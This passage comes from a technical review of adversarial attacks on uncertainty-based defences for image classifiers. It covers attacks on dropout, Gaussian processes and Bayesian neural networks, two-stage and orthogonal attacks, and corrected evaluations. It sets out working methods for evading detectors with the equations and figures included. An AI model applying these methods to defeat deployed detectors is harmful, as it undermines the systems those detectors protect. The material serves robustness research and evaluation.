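where t is the wrong label the attacker wants and L is the loss for that label.

The two terms can conflict. Suppose there are two classes, s is predictive entropy, and the network starts with 98% confidence in the right class. The entropy starts at 0.098 nats and must rise to 0.693 at the class boundary before it can fall. Until the image crosses the boundary, lowering the entropy means raising confidence in the right class. With λ = 5, the sum falls from 4.40 to 3.92 as the wrong class's probability rises from 2% to 8%, but then it increases. Gradient descent stops there, with the network still 92% confident in the right class, even though the sum would be zero if the wrong class had a probability of 1. With λ = 3, the sum falls the whole way and the attack succeeds.

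An attacker can't know the right weight in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues add that a weight that works at the end of the search may not work at the beginning, so in the worst case no single value works. In the typical failure, which they call perturbation waste, the attack uses its budget to make an image look unusually normal to the detector while the classifier still labels it correctly.

In the two-class example, the conflict disappears once the image has crossed the boundary, which suggests a search in two stages. Carlini and Wagner used one in 2017 against the density estimate, the other half of Feinman and colleagues' detector. They first found a small change that produced the wrong label. From that image they began a second search, with the added penalty

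max(−ln K(x′) − m, 0)

where K is the density estimate and m is the median of −ln K over the training images. The penalty reaches zero once the altered image has a higher density than half of the training images, so the attack gains nothing by going further. Each stage can also have its own weight. On MNIST the attack evaded the detector, but the average Euclidean change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice. Feng and colleagues later built a two-stage attack on Bayesian networks, called PGD+.

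Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight. In their selective version, each step follows the classifier's gradient when the label is not yet t and the detector's gradient when the label is t. However, when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes the last. Their orthogonal version therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Suppose the direction that favours the wrong label is (1, 1) and the direction that lowers the detector's score is (−1, 0). A step along (1, 1) would raise the score. Removing the component along the detector's direction leaves (0, 1), which still favours the wrong label and, to a first approximation, doesn't change the score.

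These methods reduced the accuracy of four protected classifiers to zero, and each detector did worse than random guessing. One detector relied on planted patterns that attract attacks and leave a recognisable trace. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate for attackers. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images, the selective attack succeeded 99.8% of the time and the orthogonal attack 100%. With the threshold set to flag half of ordinary images, the rates fell to 50.5% and 93%, so the conflict between gradients matters most when the threshold is strict. None of the four detectors measured uncertainty, but the attacks require only a score with a usable gradient. More recently, *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposed training the detector itself on images that an attacker has optimised against it.

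### Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout uncertainty

Dropout adds another difficulty, because the attacker doesn't know which units the network will switch off when it receives the image. Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty detector runs the image through the network R times and computes

U(x) = (1/R) Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/R) Σ Fᵣ(x)‖²

where Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from pass r. This is the variance of each class's probability across the passes, added up over the classes. In their tests, Carlini and Wagner used 30 passes and a threshold of 0.02.

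That threshold is strict. Suppose there are two classes and 29 of the 30 passes give the wrong one a probability of 99%. If the last pass splits 50/50, U is 0.015 and the system accepts the image. If the last pass instead gives the right class 99%, U is 0.062 and the system rejects it. The attacker has to fool nearly every version of the network that dropout can produce to get a confident wrong answer accepted.

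#### Attacks unaware of the detector

The detector did well against weak attacks. On MNIST it caught 96% of the digits altered by FGSM or by JSMA, an attack that changes the few pixels with the most influence on the output, and it flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary digits. (*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) gives the 96% as a CIFAR-10 result, but Carlini and Wagner report it for MNIST.)

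They then tried their own stronger attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t by minimising

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The Zᵢ are the logits, and the constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and getting the wrong label. The target's logit must exceed all the others by at least κ. At κ = 0, the attack stops just past the class boundary.

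The detector caught 75% of this attack's images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack used no information about the detector. Carlini and Wagner were surprised that the rate was higher on CIFAR-10, where most detectors did worse. These rates probably depend on the attack's search for a small change, which tends to leave the image near the decision boundary. Feinman and colleagues' longer attack, which moved images well past the boundary, had rarely raised dropout uncertainty on CIFAR-10.

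#### A first adaptive attempt

To take the detector into account, Carlini and Wagner first treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class, with the logit

(1 + U(x) − τ) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x)

This extra logit exceeds the largest ordinary logit exactly when U(x) is above τ, as long as the largest ordinary logit is positive. Any image that the combined classifier assigns to t therefore also passes the detector, so the attacker can run the usual attack on the combined classifier. A similar construction had beaten a separate detector network on MNIST every time. The average change was 2.31, compared with 2.05 for an undefended classifier. It mostly failed against dropout, where the detector still caught 60% of the images.

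They traced the failure to the scale of U, which depends on probabilities rather than logits. With two classes, the derivative of a probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. No single constant c works in both cases, so gradient descent performed poorly. A defender who had tested only this attack might have wrongly concluded that dropout stops many informed attackers.

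#### Fooling many fixed networks at once

Their next attack left U out of the objective. They sampled K random choices of which units to switch off, which gave K ordinary networks with fixed behaviour, and added up the attack losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′)

where ℓⱼ is the earlier loss ℓ computed with the logits of network j. If an image fools all K networks and K is large enough, a new random choice of units will very likely give the same label. Agreement on the label doesn't quite guarantee a low U, because some passes could give t a probability of 60% and others 99%. Raising κ helps by pushing all the probabilities towards 100%.

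Adding up the networks' separate losses suits this aim better than attacking their averaged prediction, although attacking the average is more effective at changing the averaged label. Suppose nine networks out of ten give the wrong class a probability of 99% and the tenth gives it 1%. The average is 89%, and its cross-entropy loss is only 0.11, so the attack can reduce the loss little further. But U is still 0.17, more than eight times the threshold. With separate losses, the tenth network alone contributes 4.6, so the attack continues to push that network towards the wrong class.

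The new attack fooled the dropout defence 98% of the time. On MNIST, the average change was 3.68, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, that is 0.13 per pixel instead of 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner judged this change close to noticeable. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 1.1, about five times the baseline but still invisible. Spread evenly, that is about five steps per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale.

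#### Why they did not call it completely broken

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and called the dropout method the only one "that is not completely broken". They explained why fooling it takes larger changes to the image by comparing the attack with a transfer attack. The attacker can't predict which units will be off, so even with full access to the weights, the image has to fool networks the attacker hasn't seen. Dropout therefore made a white-box attack nearly as hard as a black-box one. On CIFAR-10, images that transfer to another network needed changes about four times as large as images that don't, which accounts for most of the fivefold increase.

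Dropout's protection against black-box attackers is less clear. Carlini and Wagner trained two dropout networks on different subsets of MNIST and attacked one of them. The images fooled the other network 90% of the time, or 98% of the time with an average change of 4.23. In a separate test on two networks without a defence, each trained on half of the data, a 98% transfer rate required an average change of 5.1. The setups differ, so these results don't show that dropout makes transfer easier, but they give no sign that it makes transfer harder. Averaging over many dropout networks may produce images that transfer well.

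The larger changes matter when the attacker can only change an image by a limited amount. With a Euclidean limit of 2.5 on MNIST, the average change needed to fool the undefended network would be within the limit, but the average change needed to also evade the detector would exceed it. Carlini and Wagner reported average sizes, not success rates at each limit, so the share of attacks that the detector would stop at a given limit is unknown.

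This attack largely answers Smith and Gal's question for dropout. It finds points in the uncertainty gap near almost every test image without mapping uncertainty or following the gradient of U. Instead, it searches for inputs on which the networks agree, and this agreement makes the uncertainty low. Smith and Gal knew of the result and called dropout a partial exception to the failure of the other defences. An attacker could also target the dropout ensembles that Smith and Gal proposed by including networks from several training runs in the same loss. The 90% transfer rate suggests that such networks share many errors, though neither paper tested this attack on an ensemble.

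### Gaussian processes as a stronger test

Dropout is a crude approximation, and one could blame its failure on the holes that Smith and Gal found. A Gaussian process provides a test without such holes, because its uncertainty rises smoothly as an input moves away from the training data. Its similarity function, or kernel, is commonly

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. For each input, the model computes a latent mean, whose sign gives the class in a two-class problem, and a latent variance, which measures uncertainty. A further function converts them into a probability.

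With a single training example labelled +1 and a prior variance of 1, the latent mean is k and the latent variance is 1 − k². At a distance of ℓ/2 from the example, the mean is 0.88 and the variance is 0.22. At 2ℓ, they are 0.14 and 0.98, so the prediction is nearly even between the two classes and its uncertainty is high.

The formula for the variance doesn't include the training labels, so the variance measures how close an input is to the training data in general, not to its own class. An image can therefore move from near the 9s to near the 1s without its variance changing.

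#### What simple thresholds caught

Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, expected attacked inputs to lie further from the training data and so to have higher variance. They trained Gaussian process classifiers on four two-class tasks: detecting spam emails, detecting malicious PDF files, and distinguishing handwritten 1s from 9s and 3s from 8s. Their system rejected any input whose latent mean or variance fell outside the 95% interval for ordinary test data. The table shows the percentage of inputs that the system rejected. The attacks were designed against an ordinary neural network and then transferred to the Gaussian process.

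| Task | Unaltered inputs | JSMA | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.4 | Carlini and Wagner (Euclidean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8.1 | 100 | 5.9 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 versus 9 | 8.9 | 31.3 | 3.7 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 3 versus 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious PDFs | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not tested |

The thresholds rejected large changes to spam and to 1s and 9s, but at ε = 0.1 they rejected fewer attacked inputs than unaltered ones. On the other two tasks, they rejected none of the attacks shown. The result for 3s and 8s may reflect a poorly fitted model. Its latent mean averaged only about 10⁻⁸ on ordinary images, as expected if ℓ were so small that every test image looked far from the data.

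Many of these inputs did not fool the Gaussian process, so a low rejection rate is not always a failure. The Euclidean attack gives clearer evidence of failure. When Grosse and colleagues crafted inputs against a network trained to imitate a Gaussian process model, the Gaussian process classifier mislabelled 38% of the spam inputs, 43% of the 1s and 9s, and 47% of the 3s and 8s. The thresholds rejected none of the altered inputs. The attack was not designed to lower uncertainty, so an attacker could reach these points in the uncertainty gap without knowing about the thresholds.

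Grosse and colleagues suggested that this happened because the attack and the kernel both use Euclidean distance. An attack that minimizes the Euclidean distance an input moves also changes the input's similarity to the training examples very little. They proposed testing kernels based on other distances.

In a follow-up, *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) set the thresholds using correctly classified held-out data. For most attacks, the system now either rejected or correctly classified more than 90% of the inputs, and for 3s and 8s the figure was above 97%. These figures also credit the defence with attacks that would have failed without it. The Euclidean attack was again an exception, and for some FGSM attacks on spam the figure was only about 36%. Because the overall result was good, they wanted to know whether an attacker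 who targeted the two measures could still succeed.

#### High confidence and low uncertainty

They called the resulting inputs high-confidence-low-uncertainty, or HCLU, adversarial examples. The attacker solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and variance(x + δ) ≤ variance(x)

where δ is the change and the confidence is in the wrong class. The second condition replaces the threshold τ with the uncertainty of the original input. If the system would have accepted the original on the basis of its variance, it must also accept the altered version, so the attacker doesn't need to know where the threshold is.

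Grosse and colleagues chose a Gaussian process partly because they found that the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks was not very smooth. A smooth measure should be a better guide to unfamiliar inputs, and a defender could not blame a successful attack on isolated holes in the uncertainty estimate. Smoothness also helps the attacker, because the kernel has a simple gradient at every point. They also chose a Gaussian process because it acts as an implicit ensemble of infinitely many decision functions, so attacking it tests whether a larger ensemble would be a sufficient defense.

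With full access to the model, the attack succeeded on every input in three of the tasks and on 93% of the 3s and 8s. The average size of the change was 47.4 for 1s and 9s and 39.5 for malicious PDFs. Dropping the low-variance requirement altered these averages by at most 1, although the resulting examples often had higher uncertainty than the originals. One reason may be that variance pulls the predicted probability towards 50%, so aiming for 95% confidence already encourages the attacker to keep variance low.

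Those sizes are hard to interpret. Two MNIST images with pixels between 0 and 1 can't be more than 28 apart in Euclidean distance, so 47.4 must refer to a different scale or measure, and it can't be compared with Carlini and Wagner's 3.68. Grosse and colleagues argued from pictures that the altered digits still resembled their originals. However, they showed only the HCLU digit with the smallest change for each class, so a typical example may look worse. They also didn't report whether the altered PDF files would still open and work as malware, which an attacker would need.

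#### Transfer to Bayesian neural networks

Grosse and colleagues then tested the HCLU examples on models that were not used to make them. A Bayesian neural network correctly classified about 5% of the examples from the 1-versus-9 and PDF tasks, about 10% from the spam task and about 20% from the 3-versus-8 task. Its accuracy on unaltered data ranged from 91.6% to 99.2%.

The network also gave many of its wrong answers with high confidence, so low uncertainty transferred along with the errors. It had low confidence in some of its correct answers. A system that abstained when confidence was low would therefore have rejected some right answers while accepting wrong ones. Grosse and colleagues showed this in histograms but didn't choose a threshold for the Bayesian network, so the share of HCLU examples that would have passed is unknown.

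Transfer worked less well in the other direction. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced examples with a large logit margin on an ordinary network, but these did not cause high-confidence errors in the Gaussian process or the Bayesian network. Increasing κ to as much as 80 had no consistent effect on the Gaussian process. Optimizing for high softmax confidence on one model is therefore a poor substitute for targeting a Bayesian measure of uncertainty. Gray-box attackers who know or guess that the target uses uncertainty as a defence can avoid this problem by training their own Gaussian process.

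Grosse and colleagues concluded that white-box and black-box attackers can both get around Bayesian uncertainty. In their view, a defence based only on uncertainty and confidence works when the attacker uses conventional methods or doesn't know about the defence, which amounts to security by obscurity.

Their attack answers Smith and Gal's question more directly than Carlini and Wagner's does, because it includes uncertainty as an explicit condition. It also weakens the idea that better approximations would close the gaps, since it works on a Gaussian process, which already averages over infinitely many functions and has none of the holes in dropout that Smith and Gal hoped ensembles would repair. Smooth uncertainty may even be a disadvantage close to a real input. If the variance changes slowly with distance, it can't rise much within a small budget, so a change within the budget that flips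 the label is likely to pass the threshold. A defender needs uncertainty that rises sharply in the directions an attacker would choose, but a kernel based on pixel distance treats all directions alike.

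## How Bayesian neural networks hold up under attack

The attacks on dropout and Gaussian processes did not show whether a neural network with a more accurate posterior would resist better. A theory published in 2020 gave a reason to expect that it would. It predicted that an ideal Bayesian network would have no gradient for PGD and similar attacks to follow, but it did not address the uncertainty score.

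### Why averaging might cancel the gradient

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) considers an idealised network with unlimited neurons and unlimited training data. Such a network fits every point on the data manifold perfectly, so its loss is zero everywhere on the manifold. Any small step that raises the loss must therefore lead off the manifold, where no training data show what the network should output.

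Because the data don't constrain those directions, different networks can behave differently there. For any perfectly fitted network whose loss rises in some direction off the surface, another set of weights gives the same outputs on the surface and exactly the opposite gradient off it. Both networks fit the data equally well. With a prior that favours neither, the posterior gives them equal weight and their gradients cancel:

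E[∇ₓ L(x, w)] = 0, averaging over weights w from the posterior

Suppose the natural data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, and two networks give the point (a, b) scores of a + 3b and a − 3b, where a positive score means class 1. On the axis b is zero, so the networks agree. At the point (0.2, 0), an attacker with access to only the first network can lower b by 0.1, which changes that network's score from 0.2 to −0.1 and flips its predicted label. The same step raises the second network's score to 0.5, so the average of the two stays at 0.2.

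The existence of an opposite partner for each network doesn't by itself prove that the whole posterior cancels. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, later described that step as a conjecture and proved it by another route. An infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, whose average output is a weighted sum of kernel values K(x, xᵢ), one for each training point xᵢ. If the kernel depends on the dot product x·xᵢ through some function g, its slope in a direction v is

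g′(x·xᵢ) · (v·xᵢ)

When all the data lie in a flat subspace and v is perpendicular to it, v·xᵢ is zero for every training point, so the slope is also zero. A similar calculation applies to kernels based on differences between points.

These are strong assumptions. The manifold of natural photographs is not flat, although Bortolussi and colleagues expect the gradients to roughly cancel wherever only nearby training points influence the prediction. The network must also be infinitely wide and the posterior exact, and Carbone and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to this limit. Even then, the gradient vanishes only on average across the sampled networks, so each one can remain vulnerable.

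A photograph can have an adversarial example nearby even if the gradient at the photograph is exactly zero. Suppose the logit margin at a distance t from the image is 4 − 1000t². The slope at t = 0 is zero, but the margin turns negative at about t = 0.063. The gradient gives no direction to an attack that starts at the image, but it does give one to an attack that starts from a random point nearby. The theorem therefore limits what one kind of search can find, but is weaker evidence about whether an adversarial example exists within the budget.

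The cancellation occurs where the assumptions nearly hold. Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on synthetic data that lay along a line in a plane. The average slope perpendicular to the line was 0.123 for the conventionally trained network and between 0.013 and 0.048 for networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, depending on the noise level the model assumed. The slope along the line was between 1.2 and 1.5 in every case.

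### The 97% result and its re-evaluation

To see whether the protection extended to real images, Carbone and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to train a network of about 1.8 million parameters on MNIST. That is several times the size at which Feng and colleagues consider the method practical, so the sampled networks may have represented the posterior only roughly. Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 images using 15-step PGD with a budget of 0.1, averaging the gradient over 250 sampled networks. The network classified 97.0% of the attacked images correctly.

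In 2024, Feng and colleagues corrected several errors in the published code and repeated the test with 40 steps. Accuracy fell to 2.19%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for both studies.

| Network | Random signs, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Corrected FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Corrected PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 11.6 | 2.2 |
| Variational inference | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 51.5 | 0.1 |

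The two PGD figures aren't directly comparable because the re-evaluation used three times the perturbation budget. Some of the fall from 97.0% to 2.19% comes from these larger changes to the images, but the published results don't show how much.

In the original random test, however, moving each pixel up or down at random by the full 0.1 reduced the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network's accuracy to 85.0%. If both tests used the same 500 images, PGD failed to find a label-changing perturbation within the budget for at least 12% of them. Carbone and colleagues took PGD's poor performance as confirmation that the gradients had vanished. They may be right, but because PGD did worse than random perturbations, its failure can't show that the network is robust.

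#### Averaging the gradients

The original attack averaged the loss gradients of the sampled networks instead of using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The two are closely related. If pₘ is the probability that network m gives the true class and Lₘ is its loss, then

∇(−ln p̄) = Σₘ wₘ ∇Lₘ, where wₘ = pₘ / Σⱼ pⱼ

Attacking the averaged prediction gives most weight to the networks that still classify the input correctly, whereas averaging the gradients weights all networks equally, including those the attack has already fooled.

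Suppose one network gives the true class 99% and another gives it 1%. The fooled network's loss is 99 times as sensitive to its logit margin as the correct network's loss is to its own, so when the attacker averages the gradients, the fooled network dominates the direction of the next step. The average of the two losses is 2.31, which makes the attack look successful, but the averaged prediction is 50/50, with a loss of only 0.69. With the weights above, the two networks count equally.

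In the theorem's ideal limit, the two gradients are the same at the original image, because all the networks agree on the data manifold and are therefore weighted equally. Real networks disagree, so the choice of gradient matters for them.

#### Overflow and the doubled softmax

The networks also produced very large logits, and Feng and colleagues found that the resulting numerical overflow gave a gradient of zero for a large fraction of the images. With a logit margin of 100, for example, the wrong class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the right class's probability to exactly 1. The loss, its gradient and the attack's step are then all zero because of rounding, not because gradients cancel between networks. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while preparing the attack, then tested the altered images on the unscaled network.

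The remaining error was applying softmax twice, which had also weakened Smith and Gal's attack on images of cats and dogs. With ten classes, the second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23%. The loss then ranges only from 1.46, when the network assigns 100% to the right class, to 2.46, when it assigns 100% to a wrong one.

#### What remained in dispute

Feng and colleagues called the theoretical reasoning behind the theorem correct and criticized only the experiments. They added that a result about the infinite limit did not seem to explain robustness in finite networks.

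Results on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, are better evidence of how much such errors matter. Code released with a 2021 paper on certified robustness contained both the doubled softmax and the averaged gradients. Evaluated with that code, a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network had 40% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues reported about 6% at the same budget after correcting the errors.

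At small budgets the two groups' results still conflict. Bortolussi and colleagues attacked a smaller MNIST network at a budget of 0.1 and reported 86.4% accuracy under PGD with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% with variational inference and 33.4% with conventional training. Feng and colleagues tried a range of smaller budgets on their own networks and found no marked advantage for Bayesian ones. The architectures differed, and Bortolussi and colleagues again averaged the gradients. Attacking the averaged prediction of their networks at the same budget of 0.1 would resolve most of the conflict.

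Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that estimates the slope by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes, without using the model's gradients. Bayesian networks resisted it better than conventional ones, which is evidence against the view that faulty gradient code fully explains their robustness. But if the outputs have rounded to exactly 0 or 1, small changes to the input produce no measurable difference, so the overflow problem could have weakened this attack too.

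### How to test a Bayesian model

Based on these cases, Feng and colleagues advised anyone evaluating a Bayesian model to target the loss of the averaged prediction, apply softmax only once and check throughout that the gradients do not shrink to zero. Normalisation layers should use fixed values, while dropout and any other source of randomness should stay on, as they would in normal use.

Another check is to increase the perturbation budget until the model fails. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can score above chance on a balanced test set. If accuracy stays high at that budget, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. The next steps are to attack a single network with fixed weights from the posterior and then to run AutoAttack.

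In 2021 Zhang and colleagues proposed a regularised Bayesian neural network. They based its reported robustness on attacks that used the gradient of one randomly chosen network at each step. Their PGD attack also used a step size of at least 10,000 for budgets below 1, so each step moved every pixel to one end of its allowed range. After Feng and colleagues corrected the evaluation, accuracy at a budget of 0.3 fell from 25.3% to 8.6% under FGSM and from 3.6% to 0.04% under PGD.

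Their last recommendation is to use an adaptive attack, aimed at the uncertainty estimate as well as the label.

### Four inference methods under one attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks and compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout and two forms of variational inference. Parameter-space variational inference fits an independent bell curve to each weight. Function-space variational inference, which they considered the state of the art among approximate methods, compares distributions over the network's outputs instead of its weights.

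The attack budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The networks were a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, a deeper standard design. The attacker had full access to the model and drew ten networks from the posterior at each step, while the system averaged the predictions of 100.

The Bayesian networks did no better than ordinary ones at classifying attacked images. On MNIST, 40 steps of PGD reduced the small Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network's accuracy from 99.3% to 0.6%, compared with 1.1% for an ordinary network of the same design. On FashionMNIST, the Bayesian network's accuracy under attack was 6.7% and the ordinary network's was 8.0%. On CIFAR-10, the three Bayesian methods tested kept between 4.2% and 5.3%, and the ordinary network kept 4.7%.

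A Bayesian system could still be useful if it abstained on the images it got wrong. To test this, Feng and colleagues built PGD+, which has two stages:

1. Take 40 PGD steps against the accuracy of the averaged prediction, using the network's own predicted label in place of the true one.
2. From the resulting image, take 40 more steps to lower the predictive entropy, staying within the budget around the original image.

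Attacking accuracy first and then raising confidence avoids the conflict between these two aims described in the previous section. In their trials, PGD+ worked better than 80 steps against accuracy alone or an attack on a weighted sum of the two aims. However, the second stage does not require the label to stay wrong, so if the first stage fails, the second can make a correct answer more confident.

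### Average selective accuracy

The test set for detection was half clean images and half attacked ones. Average selective accuracy is the mean accuracy on the inputs that remain after the system rejects the most uncertain 0%, 1%, and so on up to 99%. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one incorrectly, a detector that rejects at random scores 50%.

Feng and colleagues give a maximum of 87.5%, for a detector that rejects all the attacked images first, and a minimum of 12.5%, for one that rejects all the clean images first. These bounds assume that accuracy changes linearly as the rejection rate rises to 50%, which isn't quite right. For example, if a perfect detector sees 100 clean and 100 attacked images and rejects 50 attacked ones, a quarter of the total, then 100 of the remaining 150 are correct. Accuracy is therefore 67%, not the 75% that a straight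 line would give. The exact bounds are about 84.7% and 15.3%. The correction matters because several of the results below are almost exactly at the lower limit.

The table gives accuracy under PGD and average selective accuracy, both as percentages. For the last column, the attacker altered out-of-distribution images to lower their entropy.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy, PGD | Detection, PGD | Detection, PGD+ | Out-of-distribution, PGD |
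|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.6 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, dropout | 0.5 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, parameter-space | 0.6 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| MNIST, function-space | 0.6 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 6.7 | 47.7 | 41.3 | 45.1 |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 5.4 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 21.4 |
| FashionMNIST, parameter-space | 5.5 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
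| FashionMNIST, function-space | 5.5 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 4.2 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, parameter-space | 5.3 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 5.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 15.2 |

For the three approximate methods the failure is nearly complete. On MNIST under PGD+, function-space variational inference scored 17.5%, so the system rejected almost all the clean images before the attacked ones. Ordinary PGD was often enough, even though it targeted only accuracy. This fits the earlier argument that an attack which keeps raising the loss past the class boundary lowers entropy as a side effect. FGSM, with its single step, did not have this effect, and every method scored between 62% and 89% against it. (A score can exceed the upper bound because FGSM left some of the attacked images correctly classified.)

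PGD+ was weaker than PGD against dropout on MNIST, where it left a higher score, and practically equal to it against parameter-space inference on CIFAR-10. An attacker can run both and keep the more successful one for each image, so the true worst-case score is probably somewhat lower than either column shows.

### Does better inference help?

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is an exception to Feng and colleagues' general description that all methods fail and come close to the minimum. On MNIST it scored 60.2% under PGD+, about ten points above chance. It misclassified more than 99% of the images attacked with PGD, but its entropy still helped separate attacked from clean images. On FashionMNIST it scored 41.3%, which was below chance but 12 points above the next best method. Feng and colleagues did not run it on CIFAR-10 because it required too much computation for larger networks.

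One explanation is that accurate inference narrows the uncertainty gaps. All four methods used the same small network on these two datasets, so the comparison is fair in that respect, and the result matches Smith and Gal's diagnosis that approximations which miss parts of the posterior understate uncertainty. But if inference quality alone explained the results, function-space inference should have come second, and it had the lowest score of all under PGD+ on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues describe it as more robust than the other two approximations, it led by less than half a point under PGD+ and trailed dropout under PGD.

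The accuracy of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior is also uncertain. The appendix describes a run on 10,000 MNIST images that discarded its first 100 samples and kept the next 100, which is a short chain for a network with about 100,000 parameters. That run reached around 96% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 99.3% in the main results, so the appendix may not describe the network in the table.

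The other explanation is that PGD+ was too weak for this model. Its second stage lowered the score of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST by only 3 points, compared with 21 for function-space inference. The attacker saw ten sampled networks at a time, while the system averaged 100. If an image fools 90 of the 100, ten networks chosen at random will all be fooled about a third of the time, and the attacker then can't detect that the other ten disagree. Feng and colleagues saw no need for more samples because ten were enough to break accuracy, but lowering the entropy of a varied set of networks may need more.

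The size of the errors supports the same conclusion. On MNIST under PGD+, the average loss on the inputs the system kept was 4.5 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and between 10.0 and 10.8 for the other methods. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's wrong answers were therefore much less confident, either because its networks disagreed or because they were less confident in general. Its loss on clean images was higher, at 0.20 compared with 0.02 or less for the other methods.

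A natural next test would be an attack like Carlini and Wagner's on dropout, which pushed every sampled network past the boundary separately. Until someone tries that, or a longer second stage with more samples, 60.2% is better read as an upper limit on this model's robustness than as a measure of it. A 2022 proof by Florian Tramèr, cited by Feng and colleagues, also gives a general reason to doubt that detection will hold where classification has failed. It shows that a reliable detector of adversarial examples could be converted into a robust classifier, though this would take a very large amount of computation.

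An attack budget of 0.3 per MNIST pixel is large, and Feng and colleagues left the effect of smaller budgets on detection to future work. The accurate posterior might detect attacks better at a budget of 0.1, where the attacker has less room to make all the networks agree.

### Lowering the uncertainty of unfamiliar images

Bayesian networks have a better record at recognising out-of-distribution inputs than at resisting attacks. Feng and colleagues tested whether this ability, which they call semantic shift detection, holds up under attack. They mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, such as digits and clothing for a network trained on digits, which should reject the clothing. Without an attack, all four methods scored about 84% on MNIST, close to the upper limit.

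The attacker altered only the unfamiliar images, using 40 PGD steps to lower the network's predictive entropy on them. This is easier than a PGD+ attack because a picture of a shoe, for example, has no correct digit. The attacker can push it towards the nearest class without having to cross a region of high entropy to leave a correct one.

As the last column of the table shows, the score for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN house numbers fell from between 77.5% and 80.5% to about 15.3%, the lowest possible value. The networks were more certain about nearly every altered house number than about nearly every real CIFAR-10 photograph, so a user who trusted the uncertainty score would have discarded the photographs and kept the house numbers. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again did best but ended below chance, at 47.2% on MNIST and 45.1% on FashionMNIST.

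### Tests from 2025

Later work has mostly supported the negative result for variational inference. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked an undefended variational network on MNIST, using 50 steps of PGD and perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 2. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel by 0.07, less than a quarter of the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues allowed. The attack cut accuracy from 96% to 6% and raised the average loss from 0.12 to 16.3, so the network was extremely confident in its wrong answers.

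The same paper includes an attack called PGD+, but its second stage raises entropy where the original lowers it. After 25 steps to lower accuracy and 25 to raise entropy, the undefended network was still right on 53% of the images. This is probably because raising the entropy of a confidently wrong prediction moves the image back towards the class boundary, and sometimes across it. The two papers' results for PGD+ are therefore not comparable, and this version provides little evidence about whether an attacker can get wrong answers past an uncertainty threshold.

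More accurate inference has been tested on a much smaller model. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, trained a network with three hidden neurons to predict wine quality from chemical measurements. They sampled its posterior with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is far more manageable at that size than for an image classifier. The attack aimed to double one wine's predicted quality and increase the uncertainty about it. With a Euclidean budget of 0.7, it raised the model's probability that the quality exceeded 7.5 from nearly zero to more than 0.9.

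An attacker could thus change the prediction even with near-exact inference. The example doesn't show that the attacker could also have kept the uncertainty low, a question the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results on MNIST leave open. Arce and colleagues also attacked a small variational network on images and found that lowering entropy was harder than raising it.

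## Attacks that change only the uncertainty estimate

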